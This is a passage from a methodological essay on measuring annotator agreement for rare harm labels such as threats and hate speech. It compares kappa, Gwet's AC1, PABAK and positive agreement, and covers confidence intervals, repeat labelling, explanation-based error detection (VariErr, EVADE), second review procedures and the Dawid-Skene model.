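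| | 5 shared marks | Marking at random (average) | No shared marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw agreement | 0.990 | 0.980 | 0.980 |
| Kappa | 0.49 | 0.00 | −0.01 |
| AC1 | 0.990 | 0.980 | 0.980 |
| PABAK | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Positive agreement | 0.50 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| Negative agreement | 0.995 | 0.990 | 0.990 |

Kilem Gwet's AC1 coefficient and the prevalence-adjusted kappa (PABAK) both stay close to 1 even if the annotators each mark 10 items without reading anything. PABAK was 0.97 for calls for violence in the Gab Hate Corpus.

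### What zero means under each baseline

Kappa, AC1 and PABAK all have the form (Ao − Ae) / (1 − Ae) and differ only in the chance baseline, Ae. The category's prevalence, p, is the share of decisions in which annotators marked it, here 1%.

| Coefficient | Baseline, Ae | Ae at 1% | A coefficient of zero means that annotators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled kappa | p² + (1 − p)² | 0.98 | match as often as if they marked items at random at the pooled rate |
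| PABAK | 0.5 | 0.50 | match on half of the items |
| AC1 | 2p(1 − p) | 0.02 | match only as often as random marking would make them differ |

The AC1 baseline for chance agreement is 2p(1 − p), where p is the share of items that annotators mark. Gwet (2008), in *Computing inter-rater reliability and its variance in the presence of high agreement*, derives it by assuming that annotators classify some items with certainty and toss a fair coin on the rest. If at least one of them tosses a coin, they agree half the time, so chance agreement is half the share of items where this happens. Nobody can observe that share, so Gwet approximates it by 4p(1 − p), which is 1 when annotators mark half of the items and close to 0 when they mark very few.

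Under AC1, a low rate of marks therefore implies that annotators rarely guessed. This is reasonable if annotators who guess are equally likely to mark the box or leave it blank, but an unsure annotator who is looking for something rare may well leave it blank. *High Agreement and High Prevalence* notes that the AC1 baseline can never exceed 0.5, even if some annotators label completely at random.

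In simulations by Menzner and Leidner, annotators ignored the items and marked each category at a fixed rate. When that rate was 20%, AC1 averaged 0.53 and PABAK 0.36, while the pooled coefficient averaged −0.01. When it was 50%, all three averages were within 0.01 of zero. The averages cover 540 simulated datasets per condition, but they can be predicted from the formulas alone. At 20%, random annotators match on 0.2² + 0.8² = 68% of decisions and the AC1 baseline is 0.32, so AC1 is (0.68 − 0.32) / (1 − 0.32) = 0.53.

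### How low agreement can fall

Two annotators who mark 10 items each can differ on at most 20 of the 1,000 items, so their raw agreement can't fall below 0.98. Menzner and Leidner give a general formula for this lower bound. For a given number of marks, agreement is lowest when the marks are spread as evenly as possible, because putting several on the same item creates matches. If there are no more marks than items, the bound is 1 − 2p for any number of annotators.

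Putting the lower bound into each coefficient gives the lowest value it could have taken. In the threat example, this is −0.01 for kappa, 0.96 for PABAK and 0.98 for AC1. An AC1 of 0.99 there is only halfway between the worst possible result and full agreement, although it looks close to perfect.

The same problem affects a coefficient that covers many categories. In Menzner and Leidner's example of four news sentences and 31 kinds of bias, AC1 was 0.90 and could not have been lower than 0.83. Deleting the 20 unused kinds reduced AC1 to 0.65 and PABAK from 0.83 to 0.52, but didn't change the pooled coefficient. An unused category has a perfect AC1 and gets the largest possible weight in the overall figure, so a project could raise its AC1 by adding harms that never occur in its data. Menzner and Leidner advise against deleting unused categories afterwards if annotators really considered them,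 so it's best to settle the list before labelling starts.

### The case for AC1

In an example from Gwet, two raters agree on 118 of 125 people (94.4%), yet Scott's pi is −0.03. Gwet argues that something is wrong with pi if it is negative for raters who agree this often.

The same paper contains a better argument. Suppose each annotator is right 95% of the time, on harmful and harmless items alike, and their errors are independent. They agree on 90.5% of items regardless of how many are harmful. Kappa is 0.81 if half of the items are harmful but 0.14 if 1% are, even though the annotators are equally accurate in both cases. AC1 is 0.81 in the first case and 0.89 in the second. Menzner and Leidner also cite simulations by other researchers in which AC1 often varied less from sample to sample than several versions of kappa.

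The argument works if the aim is to measure skill, but people who use a dataset depend on its labels, which are poor at 1% prevalence. Among 1,000 items, each annotator would correctly mark 9 or 10 as harmful and wrongly mark about 50 harmless ones, so only 16% of the marks would be right. A kappa of 0.14 describes those labels much better than an AC1 of 0.89. AC1's stability between samples is also less impressive at this prevalence, because its value can hardly vary.

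Gwet's example also looks different if the rare category is the one that matters. One rater put two people in it and the other put five, with no one in common, so if the category had been threats, the raters would not have agreed on any threat.

Vach and Gerke (2023), in *Gwet’s AC1 is not a substitute for Cohen’s kappa*, object that AC1's chance term, 2p(1 − p), is how often independent annotators would disagree, so AC1 compares observed agreement with expected disagreement. For a fixed level of raw agreement, AC1 therefore rises as prevalence moves away from one half, while kappa falls. In their example, two raters each give a positive rating 90% of the time and agree on 80% of items, the minimum those rates allow. AC1 is 0.76 and kappa is −0.11. Vach and Gerke also dispute Gwet's argument that AC1 is less biased than kappa, because the "true" value in that comparison comes from the model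 behind AC1, so AC1 was bound to come closest. They leave open whether AC1 has some separate use, with its own scale of interpretation.

For now, many researchers interpret AC1 with a scale made for kappa, by Landis and Koch, on which 0.61 to 0.80 is "substantial". *AnyGroundBench* (2026), a benchmark for finding events in videos, does this for a check in which a second annotator repeated the quality-control decisions. For surgery videos, the two decisions matched 83% of the time and AC1 was 0.782. Readers can recover the pooled kappa from these two figures if the decisions were yes/no, because the AC1 baseline equals the disagreement that pooled kappa expects:

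expected disagreement = (Ao − AC1) / (1 − AC1) = (0.83 − 0.782) / (1 − 0.782) = 0.22

Pooled kappa is then 1 − 0.17 / 0.22 = 0.23, or between 0.1 and 0.3 because the 83% is rounded. This would be far below "substantial" on the same scale.

Kappa can be exactly zero even when raw agreement is high. This happened in *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026), a study of AI harms described on social media, on subsets where one of two annotators approved every item. The paper attributes the zeros to the prevalence paradox and relies on AC1 and raw agreement, which were both high. But zero is a fair score here, because an annotator who gives every item the same label provides no evidence of being able to tell good items from bad ones. The labels may still have been right, if nearly all of the items deserved approval.

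For rare harms, pooled kappa or alpha is the better main coefficient. A project that also wants to report AC1 should give AC1's lowest possible value and choose the main coefficient before seeing any results. Menzner and Leidner likewise treat the baseline as a choice to make in advance, and use the other baselines to check how much that choice matters.

### Positive and negative agreement

Positive agreement is easier to interpret than any of these coefficients. It is the probability that an item marked by one annotator was also marked by the other. If both annotators marked a items and only one of them marked another d items, then

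positive agreement = 2a / (2a + d)

In the threat example, positive agreement is 10 / (10 + 10) = 0.50. Negative agreement is the same calculation for the blanks, 2 × 985 / (2 × 985 + 10) = 0.995. With more than two annotators, positive agreement is the share of the other annotators who also marked the same item, averaged over all the marks.

Neither figure is corrected for chance, but for positive agreement this hardly matters when a category is rare. Annotators who mark at random have a positive agreement of p, which is 0.01 here. Correcting for this gives pooled kappa exactly:

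kappa = (positive agreement − p) / (1 − p) = (0.50 − 0.01) / 0.99 = 0.49

The supposedly paradoxical kappa is thus almost the same as positive agreement, which measures agreement on the threats themselves. The chance correction matters a lot for common categories, because annotators who each mark 80% of items at random have a positive agreement of 0.80. It also matters for negative agreement when the category is rare, because annotators who each mark 1% of items at random have a negative agreement of 0.99.

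Positive agreement can also be low because one annotator is stricter. If annotator A marks 10 items and annotator B marks the same 10 plus 30 more, positive agreement is 0.40. The project should therefore also report the share of A's items that B marked (100%) and the share of B's items that A marked (25%).

### What a 91% consensus leaves out

In *Graph2Counsel*, Mandal, Arnaout and colleagues (2026) used a language model to write counselling sessions and compared them with sessions from three earlier datasets. Four clinical psychologists, all co-authors, judged 100 sets of four sessions, one from each dataset, with two psychologists per set. They ranked the sessions on four qualities, such as authenticity, with alpha between 0.65 and 0.74. They also flagged as unsafe any session in which the counsellor's language was harmful, dismissive or judgmental. Because unsafe sessions were rare,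 the researchers considered alpha unreliable for this task and instead reported that the psychologists agreed on 91% of sessions.

The 91% consensus doesn't show whether the psychologists ever found the same session unsafe. The published unsafe rates were 3.0%, 1.0%, 1.0% and 0.5%. If these are shares of 200 judgements per dataset, the psychologists selected "unsafe" 6, 2, 2 and 1 times, or 11 times in total. The 91% must then refer to the 100 sets, because disagreement on 9% of the 400 individual sessions would need at least 36 "unsafe" selections.

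The two psychologists disagreed in nine sets, so at least nine of their 11 selections had no match. They can therefore have both selected at most one session, so positive agreement is at most 0.18 and may be 0. Consensus could not have been below 89% anyway, because 11 selections can produce disagreement in at most 11 sets. AC1 for the individual sessions would have been at least 0.97.

Mandal and colleagues were right that alpha would be very imprecise with so few selections, but a percentage based on the same selections is no more informative. They could have published how many sessions both psychologists selected and how many only one did. These counts matter because the paper presents its own dataset as the safest on the basis of one selection, against two, two and six for the other datasets. The abstract also lists safety among the qualities on which the dataset did best and immediately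 gives an alpha of 0.70, although that alpha covers only the rankings.

### How many positives a project needs

The precision of positive agreement depends on how many items at least one annotator marked, not on the size of the whole sample. In the threat example there are only 15 such items per 1,000. If true agreement is 0.50, the approximate 95% confidence intervals are as follows:

| Items in a random sample | Items that at least one annotator marked | 95% interval for positive agreement |
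|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 15 | 0.26 to 0.74 |
| 10,000 | 150 | 0.42 to 0.58 |
| 40,000 | 600 | 0.46 to 0.54 |

Narrowing the interval to about 0.10 either way takes around 110 marked items, so annotators must label more than 7,000 random items twice. Perfect agreement on a few items is also weak evidence. If two annotators agree on only 74% of the items that either of them marks, they will still agree on all ten in a random sample of ten such items about one time in 20.

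Oversampling is cheaper. It means giving annotators extra items that a classifier or keyword list has flagged as suspicious. Suppose a platform has 100,000 posts and its classifier flags 2,000 of them. Two annotators label 500 flagged posts and 500 unflagged posts for threats.

| | Both mark | One marks | Neither marks | Each post stands for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suspected posts | 150 | 100 | 250 | 4 posts |
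| Other posts | 1 | 4 | 495 | 196 posts |
| Total, unweighted | 151 | 104 | 745 | |
| Total, weighted | 796 | 1,184 | 98,020 | |

Without weights, positive agreement is 0.74 and kappa is 0.68. Suspected posts make up half of the sample but only 2% of the platform. Multiplying each count by the number of posts it stands for lowers both figures to 0.57. The unweighted figures are too high for the platform as a whole because the classifier mostly found the threats that people agree on.

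The weighted figures are less precise than one would expect from a sample of 1,000, because a few unsuspected posts have a large influence on them. If one annotator had missed the only threat that both marked among the unsuspected posts, weighted positive agreement would fall from 0.57 to 0.47. The project should therefore label more of the unsuspected posts, or oversample less heavily, and publish agreement for each group separately. If it labels only suspected posts, weighting can't show how well annotators agree on the threats the classifier misses. Weighting also can't correct for changes in the annotators, who may become quicker to see threats when a large share of the posts contain one.

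### Confidence intervals for items and annotators

James considers confidence intervals essential for any agreement figure. The usual way to get one is a bootstrap. The computer draws 1,000 items at random with replacement from a sample of 1,000, so some appear several times and others not at all, and then recalculates the coefficient. After a few thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the results form the interval.

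Each draw has to take a whole item with all of its labels. Drawing individual labels would separate the pairs whose agreement the project is measuring, and drawing categories separately would lose the connection between, for example, hate and harassment on the same post. Items from the same conversation are probably alike, so it is safer to draw whole conversations.

If suspected items were oversampled, the computer should draw them separately from the other items and apply the weights each time it resamples. *Whose Safety?* (2026), which used two language models to label research papers on AI safety, resampled this way, with 2,000 draws within each group of papers. In one group, every paper had the same label by design, so kappa was undefined, as alpha was for sexual content in the ten-item example. The study reported raw agreement and AC1 for that group instead.

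A bootstrap can't produce disagreement that the sample doesn't contain. If both annotators marked the same three threats and no others, every resample that includes a threat gives a perfect score, so the interval runs from 1 to 1. In that case, the project should report the three threats and leave out the interval.

Gwet warns in *Large sample variance of Fleiss generalized kappa* that the standard variance formula for Fleiss' kappa, used in SPSS and the R package "rel", is not valid for confidence intervals. The formula assumes that annotators agree no more than chance predicts, so it can only be used to test whether they agree more than that.

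Resampling items does not show how much agreement might have differed with other annotators. Gwet (2008), in *Variance Estimation of Nominal-Scale Inter-Rater Reliability with Random Selection of Raters*, uses a study in which nine psychologists sorted 40 images of adolescents into five stages of physical development. Kappa was 0.62 with all nine included. Leaving out one psychologist raised it to 0.69, and leaving out another lowered it to 0.60. Leaving out each possible pair gave values from 0.59 to 0.72.

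An interval computed by resampling items alone applies only to the annotators who labelled them. If a project will hire others from the same pool, the bootstrap should resample annotators as well as items. It should leave out comparisons between copies of the same annotator, which always agree and would inflate the coefficient. Two or three annotators are too few to resample, so a project can instead report the coefficient for each pair and state that the interval accounts only for variation in items.

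## Finding labelling mistakes with repeat labels, stated reasons and second review

Even a precise agreement figure doesn't show how much of the disagreement comes from carelessness. This matters because more training might fix carelessness, while honest differences in judgment may need a clearer policy.

A labelling mistake is a label that the annotator would withdraw after a careful second look under the same policy. A project can test for mistakes by arranging the second look and counting the withdrawals, without knowing the correct answer in advance. That helps with an item like the Haddad comment, which has more than one correct answer. But annotators can't find every mistake alone. Someone who believes that an attack on a religion can never be harassment will stand by a "not harassment" label until a colleague points to the part of the policy that contradicts this belief.

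### Votes, speed and distance from the consensus

Annotation projects usually settle disagreements by vote. *Web(er) of Hate* (2025), a survey of hate speech datasets, found 48 that used a simple majority, 27 that brought in extra annotators, eight that held meetings and nine that discarded contested items. Voting works well when annotators make mistakes independently. If three annotators each get 10% of yes/no questions wrong, the majority is wrong on only 2.8%. Voting works badly when two of them misread an item in the same way or when only the third recognises a coded insult, so being outvoted doesn't show that a label was a mistake.

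Removing annotators who often differ from the rest has the same weakness. *Balancing Quality and Variation* (Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues, 2025) tested three such methods on safety ratings that 123 people gave to the same 350 items. Earlier quality checks had identified 19 of these people as spammers, who weren't doing the task properly. The methods did best when they removed only the lowest-scoring 2% to 4% of annotators. Removing more than about 5% tended to discard people who genuinely disagreed, and it moved the average ratings away from those of the non-spammers. Most spammers' answers looked like everyone else's. The few who stood out mostly repeated one answer, and someone who always picks the most common answer will often agree with the majority.

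Labelling speed is also a poor guide to mistakes, except at the extreme. In *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora*, Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues (2026) recorded the times at which three students labelled each of 3,565 tweets in Setswana, a southern African language. Kappa fell from 0.92 in the first batch to 0.60 in the seventh, but the students were about as fast on tweets they agreed about as on the others. Two of them gave longer runs of identical labels in the later batches, which is a more direct sign of inattention. Kappa was 0.98 for tweets that all three labelled within a minute of each other and 0.65 for those they labelled more than a day apart. The students were supposed to work independently, but three people who label the same tweet in the same minute may be sitting together, so I would want to rule that out before treating 0.98 as a sign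 of quality.

Extremely fast answers are more suspicious. *Are Language Models Worse than Humans at Following Prompts?* (2023) excluded 93 of its 597 participants, who had finished five questions in under 33 seconds and formed a separate cluster from the rest. But *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026) kept an unusually fast annotator, a professional reader who worked at a steady pace and whose ratings didn't skew the results. Unusual speed is a reason to check someone's labels, but it doesn't show which ones are wrong.

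Control items, which have a known answer, mainly catch annotators who aren't reading. Suppose a project uses eight yes/no controls and drops anyone who fails one. An annotator who clicks at random on 20% of items gets 10% wrong on average and has a 43% chance of passing all eight. A careful annotator who slips on 2% of items has a 15% chance of being dropped. The controls should include both yes and no answers, since someone who labels everything hateful will pass every control that is obviously hateful. The answers must also be clear. *Understanding and Predicting Human Label Variation in Natural Language Inference through Explanation* (2023) reports that 12 items were chosen as controls because earlier annotators had labelled them unanimously, but new annotators gave them varying labels.

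### Repeat labels

Repeat labels are used to check whether an annotator gives the same item the same label twice. After a delay, the project returns items the annotator has already labelled to their queue without marking them as repeats. If the label changes, the cause can't be a difference between annotators.

Suppose annotators answer a yes/no question, and about half of the answers are yes. An annotator gives a repeated item the same answer 90% of the time, and two annotators agree 75% of the time. Assume that each annotator has an underlying judgement of every item and that slips sometimes reverse it. Let s be self-agreement, A the agreement between annotators, and d the share of items on which two annotators' underlying judgements differ. When their judgements are the same, they match as often as one person matches themselves, which is s. When their judgements differ, they match only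 if exactly one of them slips, which happens 1 − s of the time. Therefore

A = (1 − d)s + d(1 − s)

and

d = (s − A) / (2s − 1) = (0.90 − 0.75) / 0.80 = 0.19

The annotators' labels differ on 25% of items, but their judgements differ on about 19%. Roughly 5% of each annotator's labels are mistakes.

This calculation assumes that slips are independent, equally likely in both directions, and equally common across items and annotators. It also assumes that annotators don't remember their first answer or change their minds between rounds. These assumptions matter a lot:

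- If memory had raised self-agreement to 90% from a true 85%, d would be 14%.
- If all slips and real differences occurred on the harder half of the items, d would be 25%.
- With only 100 repeats, the 95% interval for self-agreement runs from about 84% to 96%, which puts d anywhere from 13% to 23% even if the 75% is exact.

Statistical models of annotators can relax some of these assumptions, but they can't make up for having too few repeats.

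Abercrombie, Hovy and Prabhakaran (2023), in *Temporal and Second Language Influence on Intra-Annotator Agreement and Stability*, tried repeat labelling on hate speech. German speakers who were fluent in English labelled 96 texts, half in each language, and labelled them again two to eight weeks later, with half of the texts switched to the other language. Of the 28 people who finished both rounds, 22 passed every control item. Including the other six made little difference to agreement.

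The 22 people gave the same label both times on 74.5% of texts (a kappa of 0.49), and two different people agreed on 64.2%. By the formula above, their underlying judgements differed on about 21% of texts. If they had all held the same judgements, this much inconsistency would still have made them disagree on 25.5% of texts. They actually disagreed on 35.8%, so most of the disagreement could have occurred without any lasting difference between people. Switching language didn't make them less consistent, as self-agreement was 76.9% with a switch and 72.3% without.

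But these changed answers weren't necessarily mistakes. The instructions were deliberately brief to encourage personal judgements, and some people may have had no firm view of a borderline text. Nobody asked them which of their two labels they would withdraw. Similarly, if an annotator had to choose one category for the Haddad comment and picked hate in March and harassment in April, the change alone wouldn't show that either label was a mistake.

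Better-trained annotators are often more consistent. Abercrombie and colleagues note that the students who labelled *ConvAbuse* had a self-agreement kappa of 0.89. In *ToxiFrench* (2025), the main annotator relabelled 500 comments and matched their own earlier labels 97% to 98% of the time. A second annotator agreed with the first on only about 90%, so inconsistency explains little of the disagreement between them.

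Expertise doesn't guarantee consistency, though. Shvets (2026), in *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not*, studied one expert who divided three Sumerian myths into episodes and labelled each episode's role in the plot, then repeated this twice over several months. Kappa was 0.47 to 0.73 for where episodes began but only 0.17 to 0.29 for the labels, even though the expert had designed them. In two of the myths, the same label often started one step earlier or later in one round than in another. Something similar could happen in a long conversation if an annotator is sure that a threat develops but unsure which message it starts at.

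Repeated items should look new to annotators. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) reversed the order of the two responses in each repeated pair, so annotators couldn't rely on remembering which side they had favoured. Their ratings changed by an average of 0.21 to 0.33 points on a five-point scale, depending on the question. If a form has several boxes, a project should calculate self-agreement for each category. For rare categories, the repeats need to include items the annotator marked the first time, because leaving a box blank twice is weak evidence of consistency.

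### VariErr: explaining a label, then judging the explanation

Repeat labels can show that a label is unstable, but not why. In *VariErr NLI*, Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024) asked annotators to explain their labels and later judge the explanations. The task was natural language inference, deciding whether one text makes a statement true, makes it false or does neither. The 500 items came from a collection already known for disagreement among annotators.

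In the first round, four annotators gave each item one or more labels and wrote a one-sentence explanation for each label, producing 1,933 explanations. At least a month later, the same four people saw all the explanations for each item, including their own, without names. They judged whether each explanation made sense for its label, giving 7,732 judgements. A label counted as a mistake if none of the annotators who had given it approved their own explanation.

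In one example, annotators read that a newspaper insert might cost as little as 5 or 6 cents, then judged the statement that inserts can cost as much as $5. One annotator labelled the statement true, explaining "5 dollars for a piece of newspaper", but later rejected this, as did the other three. A second annotator labelled it false because the text gives the price in cents, not dollars. This annotator also withdrew the label, although two colleagues still found the explanation reasonable. Both labels counted as mistakes, but the second is much less clearly wrong.

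Of the 878 labels, counting each label once per item, 129 (14.7%) were mistakes. Removing the explanations that their authors didn't approve raised alpha with MASI distance from 0.35 to 0.50. The items still had an average of 1.5 labels each, which means much of the variation remained. The method is labour-intensive, at about 41 hours per annotator for 500 items.

It is important that annotators explain their labels during the first round. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) points out that explanations written then capture the annotator's reasoning at the time, not a later rationalisation. Highlighting words, as in HateXplain, takes less effort, but it shows only which words an annotator relied on, not how the annotator applied the policy to them.

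The second round also has weaknesses, because annotators could be persuaded by a colleague's explanation or recognise their own and defend it. They approved 88.6% of their own explanations, while a majority of their colleagues approved 82.8%. The gap may partly reflect loyalty to their own work, but annotators also know best what they meant.

Weber-Genzel and colleagues then tested whether other methods could find the 129 mistakes. Each method ranked all 878 labels from most to least suspicious.

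| Basis for the ranking | Mistakes among the 100 most suspicious labels |
|---|---|
| Random order | 15 |
| A small language model found the label hard to learn | 24 |
| Few of 100 crowdworkers chose the label | 35 |
| Few of the four annotators chose the label | 42 |
| GPT-4 judged the explanations weak | 46 |
| The other annotators rarely approved the explanations | 47 |

Unpopular labels were more likely to be mistakes, but more than half of the 100 least popular ones were not, so deleting all 100 would have removed more defensible labels than mistakes. Such rankings are better for deciding which labels to review first. Using the small model to break ties between equally unpopular labels gave the best ranking overall.

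### EVADE: language models that write and check the explanations

*EVADE* (Zuo, Plank and Peng, 2025) replaced the people in both rounds with language models. Four open models from the Llama and Qwen families wrote explanations for each possible label on the VariErr items, then scored how well each explanation supported its label. The instructions let them skip any label they couldn't reasonably justify, but they almost never skipped one. Three of the models explained all three labels on every item, and the fourth averaged 2.87 labels per item, compared with 1.76 for the human annotators.

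The models also gave high scores when they rated one explanation at a time, averaging between 0.71 and 0.85 out of 1. Scores fell when a model saw the competing explanations together. The best combination of model and method found 31 mistakes among its 100 most suspicious labels, fewer than GPT-4 had found when judging human explanations. Current models may well do better than these older ones, but a project would need to check that on its own labels.

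Zuo and colleagues also removed from VariErr the labels that the models had rejected, then trained small classifiers on the rest to predict how 100 crowdworkers had labelled other items. The classifiers' F1 score, a common measure of classification accuracy, rose in all 24 comparisons. Removing the labels that human annotators had withdrawn lowered it. Zuo and colleagues take this as evidence that the models' error detection is useful. However, the classifiers' predictions matched the full spread of crowdworkers' answers less closely in 23 of the 24 comparisons. Crowdworkers also make mistakes, so a classifier that predicts their answers better hasn't necessarily learned from more accurate labels.

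### How much disagreement is error

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, studied two datasets in which people compared pairs of chatbot responses. Preferences diverged on 39% of the pairs in one dataset and 24% in the other. The researchers found that factors such as length, complexity or an unclear prompt influenced more than 75% of these disagreements. Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank (2025), in *Position*, cite this work as showing that fewer than 25% of the disagreements were pure annotation error.

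That figure is weaker evidence than it sounds because Zhang and colleagues assigned causes by reading the examples themselves, without asking the annotators whether they would withdraw any labels. Their "errors" category, which covers 14% of disagreements in one dataset and 24% in the other, refers to faults in the chatbot's responses. A disagreement could also have several causes, and the percentages add up to about 160% in each dataset. For example, one annotator might have misread a response that another disliked for its length. The study makes it plausible that taste explains most of these disagreements, but it doesn't measure how many mistakes annotators made.

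The share of disagreements caused by mistakes also varies within a project. When the *ToxiREX* annotators reviewed their English labels, mistakes alone explained about 4% of the disagreements on one question and all of them on another, which had only about four. A new project therefore has to measure its own error rate, preferably for each category.

### A second review for harm labels

A second review should start with a sample that includes items the annotators agreed on, because two annotators can miss the same threat or misread the policy in the same way. They can also agree for different reasons, which *Ecologically Valid Explanations for Label Variation in NLI* (2023) found in about 13% of its data.

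Suppose two annotators have labelled 10,000 items and disagree on 1,000. Reviewers check 200 of the disagreements and 200 of the agreements, and find mistakes in 80 of the disagreements and 4 of the agreements. Scaled up, that is 400 items with mistakes among the disagreements and 180 among the agreements, so reviewing only disagreements would have missed almost a third of the items with mistakes. The estimate of 180 is very uncertain, with a 95% interval from about 50 to 450. For a rare harm, the project should also review extra items that both annotators left blank but a classifier flags, and weight the results to account for the extra sampling.

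The reviewer should label each item before seeing the first labels. *What the Middleman Delivers* (2026), a study of companies that resell access to language models, used review sheets that hid the initial labels and the company behind each answer. It calculated agreement before any discussion and stored the final labels separately, so the original disagreements remained visible. For *Something Just Like TRuST* (2025), a toxicity dataset, annotators checked existing labels while doing another task, and only the labels they judged wrong went to a new vote. This takes less work, but a wrong label that looks reasonable may never reach that vote.

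Once the reviewer has finished, the original annotator should also label the item again without seeing any earlier labels. Then both people can see all the labels and the explanations written at the time, without names and in random order. Each says which labels they would keep. Only a label that its own author withdraws counts as a labelling mistake, and the project records a reason code for every difference. Here is how the codes would apply if one annotator ticked hate and harassment for the Haddad comment and another ticked only hate:

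| Reason code | What happened | Is the missing tick a mistake? |
|---|---|---|
| Missed text | The second annotator overlooked "Nobody should speak to him" | Yes, if the annotator now adds harassment |
| Wrong target | The second annotator thought the comment attacked only a religious group | Yes, if the annotator now adds harassment |
| Misread policy | The second annotator thought an item could not be both hate and harassment | Yes, if the policy clearly allows both and the annotator accepts this |
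| Both labels valid | The policy doesn't say whether to tick every category or only the main one | No |
| Unresolved | Both annotators understand the other's reasoning and still disagree | No |

A reviewer who chooses the code "misread policy" should have to quote the sentence that the annotator misread, because otherwise the code becomes a way of blaming annotators for gaps in the policy. The form should also allow more than one code. When the *ToxiREX* annotators considered all their answers about a comment together, 43% of the comments had a combination of causes, such as a mistake by one annotator and a legitimate difference between the other two.

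### Deference and invented reasons

People who see a suggested label tend to accept it. *Quality and Efficiency of Manual Annotation* (2023) found that annotators agreed more when they all started from the same automatic suggestions, while their accuracy stayed about the same. In such a case, part of the increase in agreement comes from annotators accepting the same suggestions.

In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 people to check greenhouse gas figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. Participants caught 82% of errors such as confused digits, but only 31% of those that required understanding the rules. People with a more favourable view of AI missed more errors, and offering a bonus for accuracy made no clear difference. Harm labels depend heavily on rules, so reviewers may well miss policy errors more often than misclicks. But this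 was a table-reading task, and reviewers may defer more or less to a colleague than to an AI.

Participants who had to type in the correct value whenever they rejected a figure rejected fewer figures, but they were no less accurate, because they also rejected fewer correct ones. The equivalent in a second review would be asking for a written reason only when the reviewer overturns a label. It is better to require a reason either way, so that agreeing isn't less work.

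Requiring reasons can also lead people to invent them. A reviewer who has to choose a code for every disagreement will usually find one that sounds right, and the EVADE models show how easy it is to write an argument for almost any label. Reviewers therefore need the option to answer "unresolved". Two reviewers should also code some of the same items independently. When Zhang and colleagues did this for the causes of disagreement, alpha with MASI distance was 0.68 for one dataset and 0.62 for the other, so even the people who devised the codes often applied them differently.

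A project can test for invented reasons by warning reviewers that some labels will be made up, then adding a few to the review. For example, it could add a sexual content label to a comment that nobody had marked as sexual. If reviewers accept made-up labels almost as often as real ones, they are mostly choosing "both labels valid" to be polite.

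## Telling ambiguous items from annotators who apply different standards

Disagreement that remains after a second review has two main sources. Some items are ambiguous because the text or the policy supports more than one label, so even careful annotators disagree on them. Some annotators also apply different standards because they read the policy differently or consider different things harmful, and they will keep disagreeing in the same way on new items. An ambiguous item may need more context, a clearer policy or a form that accepts several labels. When annotators apply different standards, they need training, or the project needs to decide whose standard the labels should follow.

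### Patterns that agreement coefficients miss

Suppose four annotators in each of two projects decide whether 100 items are harassment. In both projects, all four say yes on 30 items and no on 46, and they split two against two on the other 24. In Project 1 the sides change, and each of the six possible pairs of annotators forms the yes side on four of the 24. In Project 2, annotators A and B say yes and C and D say no on all 24.

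| | Project 1 | Project 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Items on which A and B differ | 16 | 0 |
| Items on which C and D differ | 16 | 0 |
| Items on which each of the other four pairs differs | 16 | 24 |
| Items A marks as harassment | 42 | 54 |
| Items C marks as harassment | 42 | 30 |
| Fleiss' kappa | 0.67 | 0.67 |

Kappa is the same for both projects because it averages over all pairs. Project 1 looks like a set of items that are hard for everyone, and Project 2 looks like annotators applying two different standards. A project can check this from its existing labels by calculating agreement for each pair of annotators and counting how often each person ticks each category. Each pair needs a fair number of shared items, though. If two annotators' true disagreement rate is 16% and they share only 50 items, their measured disagreement rate could easily be anywhere from 6% to 26%.

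The pattern suggests a cause but doesn't prove it. In Project 2 the policy may have a gap that A and B happened to fill in the same way, perhaps because they trained together. Each likely cause therefore needs its own test:

| Pattern | Likely cause | Confirming test | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annotators split on an item, and the sides keep changing | The text is unclear or lacks context | Add the earlier messages or identify the target, then have new annotators label it | Show the context, or accept several labels |
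| Everyone splits on one type of item, such as quoted slurs | The policy has a gap | Compare new annotators under the old and new wording | Rewrite the policy |
| Under forced choice, labels alternate between two categories | Both categories are true | Let annotators tick both | Change the form |
| One annotator ticks a category far more often, whatever the topic | A lower threshold | Ask what the policy requires on borderline items | Train with worked examples, or report the difference |
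| The same people side together on one topic | Different values, or knowledge that only some of them have | Ask separately what the policy says and what the annotator thinks | Recruit people who know the topic, or decide whose standard applies |

If annotators were asked to apply a policy (prescriptive labelling), a stable difference in their standards means that the policy or the training has failed, but if they were asked for their own views (descriptive labelling), the difference is part of the result. The worst case is when the project's designers never choose between the two. If the instructions define hate and the form then asks "Do you find this harmful?", some annotators will apply the definition and others will answer from personal belief, and nobody can fully separate the two kinds of answer afterwards.

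### Dawid and Skene's hidden true label

Many projects resolve disagreement with a statistical model instead of a vote. The classic model, which Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published in 1979, assumes that every item has one true label that nobody observes. Each annotator has an error table, which gives the chance that they pick each label for each possible true label, such as hate or harassment. The algorithm starts with a guess at the true labels, such as the majority vote, and uses it to estimate everyone's table. It then uses the tables to re-estimate the true labels, and repeats both steps until the estimates stop changing.

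To re-estimate an item, the computer takes each possible true label, starts with how common that label is, and multiplies by each annotator's chance of giving the answer they gave. Suppose 20% of items contain threats. A and B each catch 60% of threats and wrongly flag 10% of harmless items, while C catches 90% and wrongly flags 1%. C flags an item and the other two don't:

- If it is a threat: 0.2 × 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.0288
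- If it is harmless: 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.0065

The probability of a threat is 0.0288 / (0.0288 + 0.0065) = 82%, even though C was outvoted. This improves on majority voting when the question has one right answer and annotators differ in skill.

The model gives misleading results when two labels are both correct. Suppose three annotators who understand every item perfectly label 100 items under forced choice. Of these items, 40 are only hate, 40 are only harassment, and 20 are both, like the comment about Haddad. On the 20 items that are both, A and B always pick hate and C always picks harassment. In the best-fitting solution, 60 items are hate and 40 are harassment, A and B make no errors, and C mistakes a third of the hate items for harassment. This solution reproduces the labels exactly, so checking the model's fit would not reveal the problem. If the project then dropped C as unreliable,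 it would lose an annotator who had made no mistakes.

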